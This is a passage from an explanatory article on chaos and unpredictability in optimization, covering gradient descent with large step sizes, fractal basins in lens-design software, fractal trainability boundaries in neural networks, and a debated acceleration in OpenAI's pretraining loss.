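Pretrained networks were far more stable when Kwok and colleagues trained them on a new task, but more pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, the most pretrained version of the language model MultiBERT had the largest barriers.

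Gradient descent can be chaotic in the strict sense too. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves this for the problem of finding two numbers, u and v, whose product is a given number y. The loss, ½(uv − y)², is zero for every pair with the right product, so there are infinitely many solutions.

With y = 1, a starting point of u = v = 2 and a step size of 2/3, the first step moves both numbers to −2, the second moves them back to 2, and the cycle repeats forever. Larger step sizes make both numbers grow in magnitude without limit. Almost all smaller step sizes lead to a solution, but a step size of 1/3 moves both numbers to 0, where the slope is zero and the process stops.

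Near the boundary between starts that succeed and starts that fail, the solution depends on arbitrarily small details of the start. With a step size of 0.1, starts from a tiny patch on this boundary can lead to solutions anywhere between 1 × 1 and about 4.47 × 0.22. All of them have zero loss, so the loss is predictable even though the solution is not. The sensitivity disappears with smaller steps. Liang and Montúfar also found chaotic behaviour in experiments with deeper networks trained on real data.

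### When the quality of the result is unpredictable

Lens designers face a more serious version of the problem, because some of the solutions their software might reach are better than others. A design program starts from a rough lens and adjusts its curvatures and thicknesses to reduce an error function. It usually stops at a local minimum, a design that no small change would improve. Designers tend to assume that similar starting lenses will lead to the same minimum.

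Van Turnhout and Bociort (2007), in *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization*, found that optical design software often behaves unpredictably when programmers tune it only for speed. The usual method, damped least squares, approximates the errors as linear functions of the design variables and moves to the point where that approximation makes them smallest. A damping factor limits the size of each step. With too little damping, the design moves chaotically for a while before it settles, and starting points very close together can end at different minima.

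*Instabilities and fractal basins of attraction in optical system optimization* (van Turnhout and Bociort, 2008) maps the designs an optimization program reached when it could change two curvatures in a pair of lenses. With strong damping, smooth borders separated the starting points that led to different designs. With a tenth of the damping, these regions became finely mixed, with fractal dimensions between 1.16 and 1.87. Replacing the program's jumps with a nearly continuous descent made the borders smooth again, but the calculation took much longer. The fractal borders therefore came from the program's search method, not from the lens problem itself.

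An unpredictable path can lead to a much worse result in practice. SPIE's *Are well-known optical design tools sometimes unpredictable?* describes a test on a Double Gauss lens, a common type of camera lens, with seven variables. Commercial software, run from about a million starting points, produced three designs. Two of them had error functions about 30 times as large as the third's, and the starting points for good and bad designs were thoroughly mixed. A user who knew that the program would reach a local minimum could still predict little about how good the lens would be.

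Chaos can also help an optimizer escape a poor design. *Chaotic behavior in an algorithm to escape from poor local minima* (van Turnhout and Bociort, 2009) describes a change to the program that lets it temporarily make the lens worse. As the damping parameter was reduced, one minimum lost its stability at about 0.000138, and the program alternated between two designs. At 0.000095 it cycled through four, and at 0.000086 through eight. Below that it became chaotic. The designs on the chaotic attractor were no better than the original minimum. But in another example, lower damping caused a crisis that destroyed the attractor, and the program escaped to a better minimum after a period of chaotic motion.

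For neural networks, a similar problem arises in choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If it is too high, training diverges and the loss grows instead of falling. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the border between successful and failed training for a network with 272 weights. He gave its two layers separate learning rates and trained it for 500 steps or more with each combination on a fine grid, keeping everything else the same. He then zoomed in on part of the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude.

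He found fractal borders in all six versions of the experiment, including one that trained the network on random batches of examples. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) lists his estimates of the fractal dimension, which range from 1.17 to 1.98. By the rule for fractal basin boundaries, a dimension of 1.17 means that a forecaster must know the learning rates about 16 times more precisely to cut the share of uncertain cases tenfold. With a dimension of 1.98, the same cut would require 10⁵⁰ times the precision, if that dimension held at every scale.

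These numbers apply only near the border. Well inside either region, small changes in the learning rates don't change whether training succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein also used a loose test for success, counting a run as converging if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss. He chose where to zoom in by hand, and notes that some parts of the border are not fractal. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and a simple formula describes its progress. But engineers can't always avoid the border, because the best learning rates tend to lie near it.

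Later work found similar borders both in simpler cases and in more realistic ones. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a ripple to a simple loss function produces a fractal border if the ripple is strong enough to create dips. For the problem of finding two factors, Liang and Montúfar found that the border becomes fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249, if the loss also penalises large values of u and v. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like borders for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

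### A trend across different models

Kwok and colleagues' experiment shows how repeatable one training recipe is. But forecasts of AI progress usually depend on a trend across models that developers trained with different recipes, data and amounts of computing power. Such a trend can break even if every recipe gives the same loss each time it is run.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

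They fitted two straight lines to the losses. The first falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and the second by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line for nine months would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.017, but on the second line it fell by about 0.117.

Part of the change may come from the measurements. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve could be an artefact, but thezvi doubts this and thinks progress is speeding up.

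If the change is real, it may have ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, which any alternative has to improve on, not as an established fact. In this account, the cause was a new training recipe rather than sensitivity to small changes, much as a change in heating moves the Lorenz attractor. A forecaster could not have predicted the timing from the earlier losses alone.

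Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave much about a model's capabilities unknown. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to thezvi, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. thezvi also quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.
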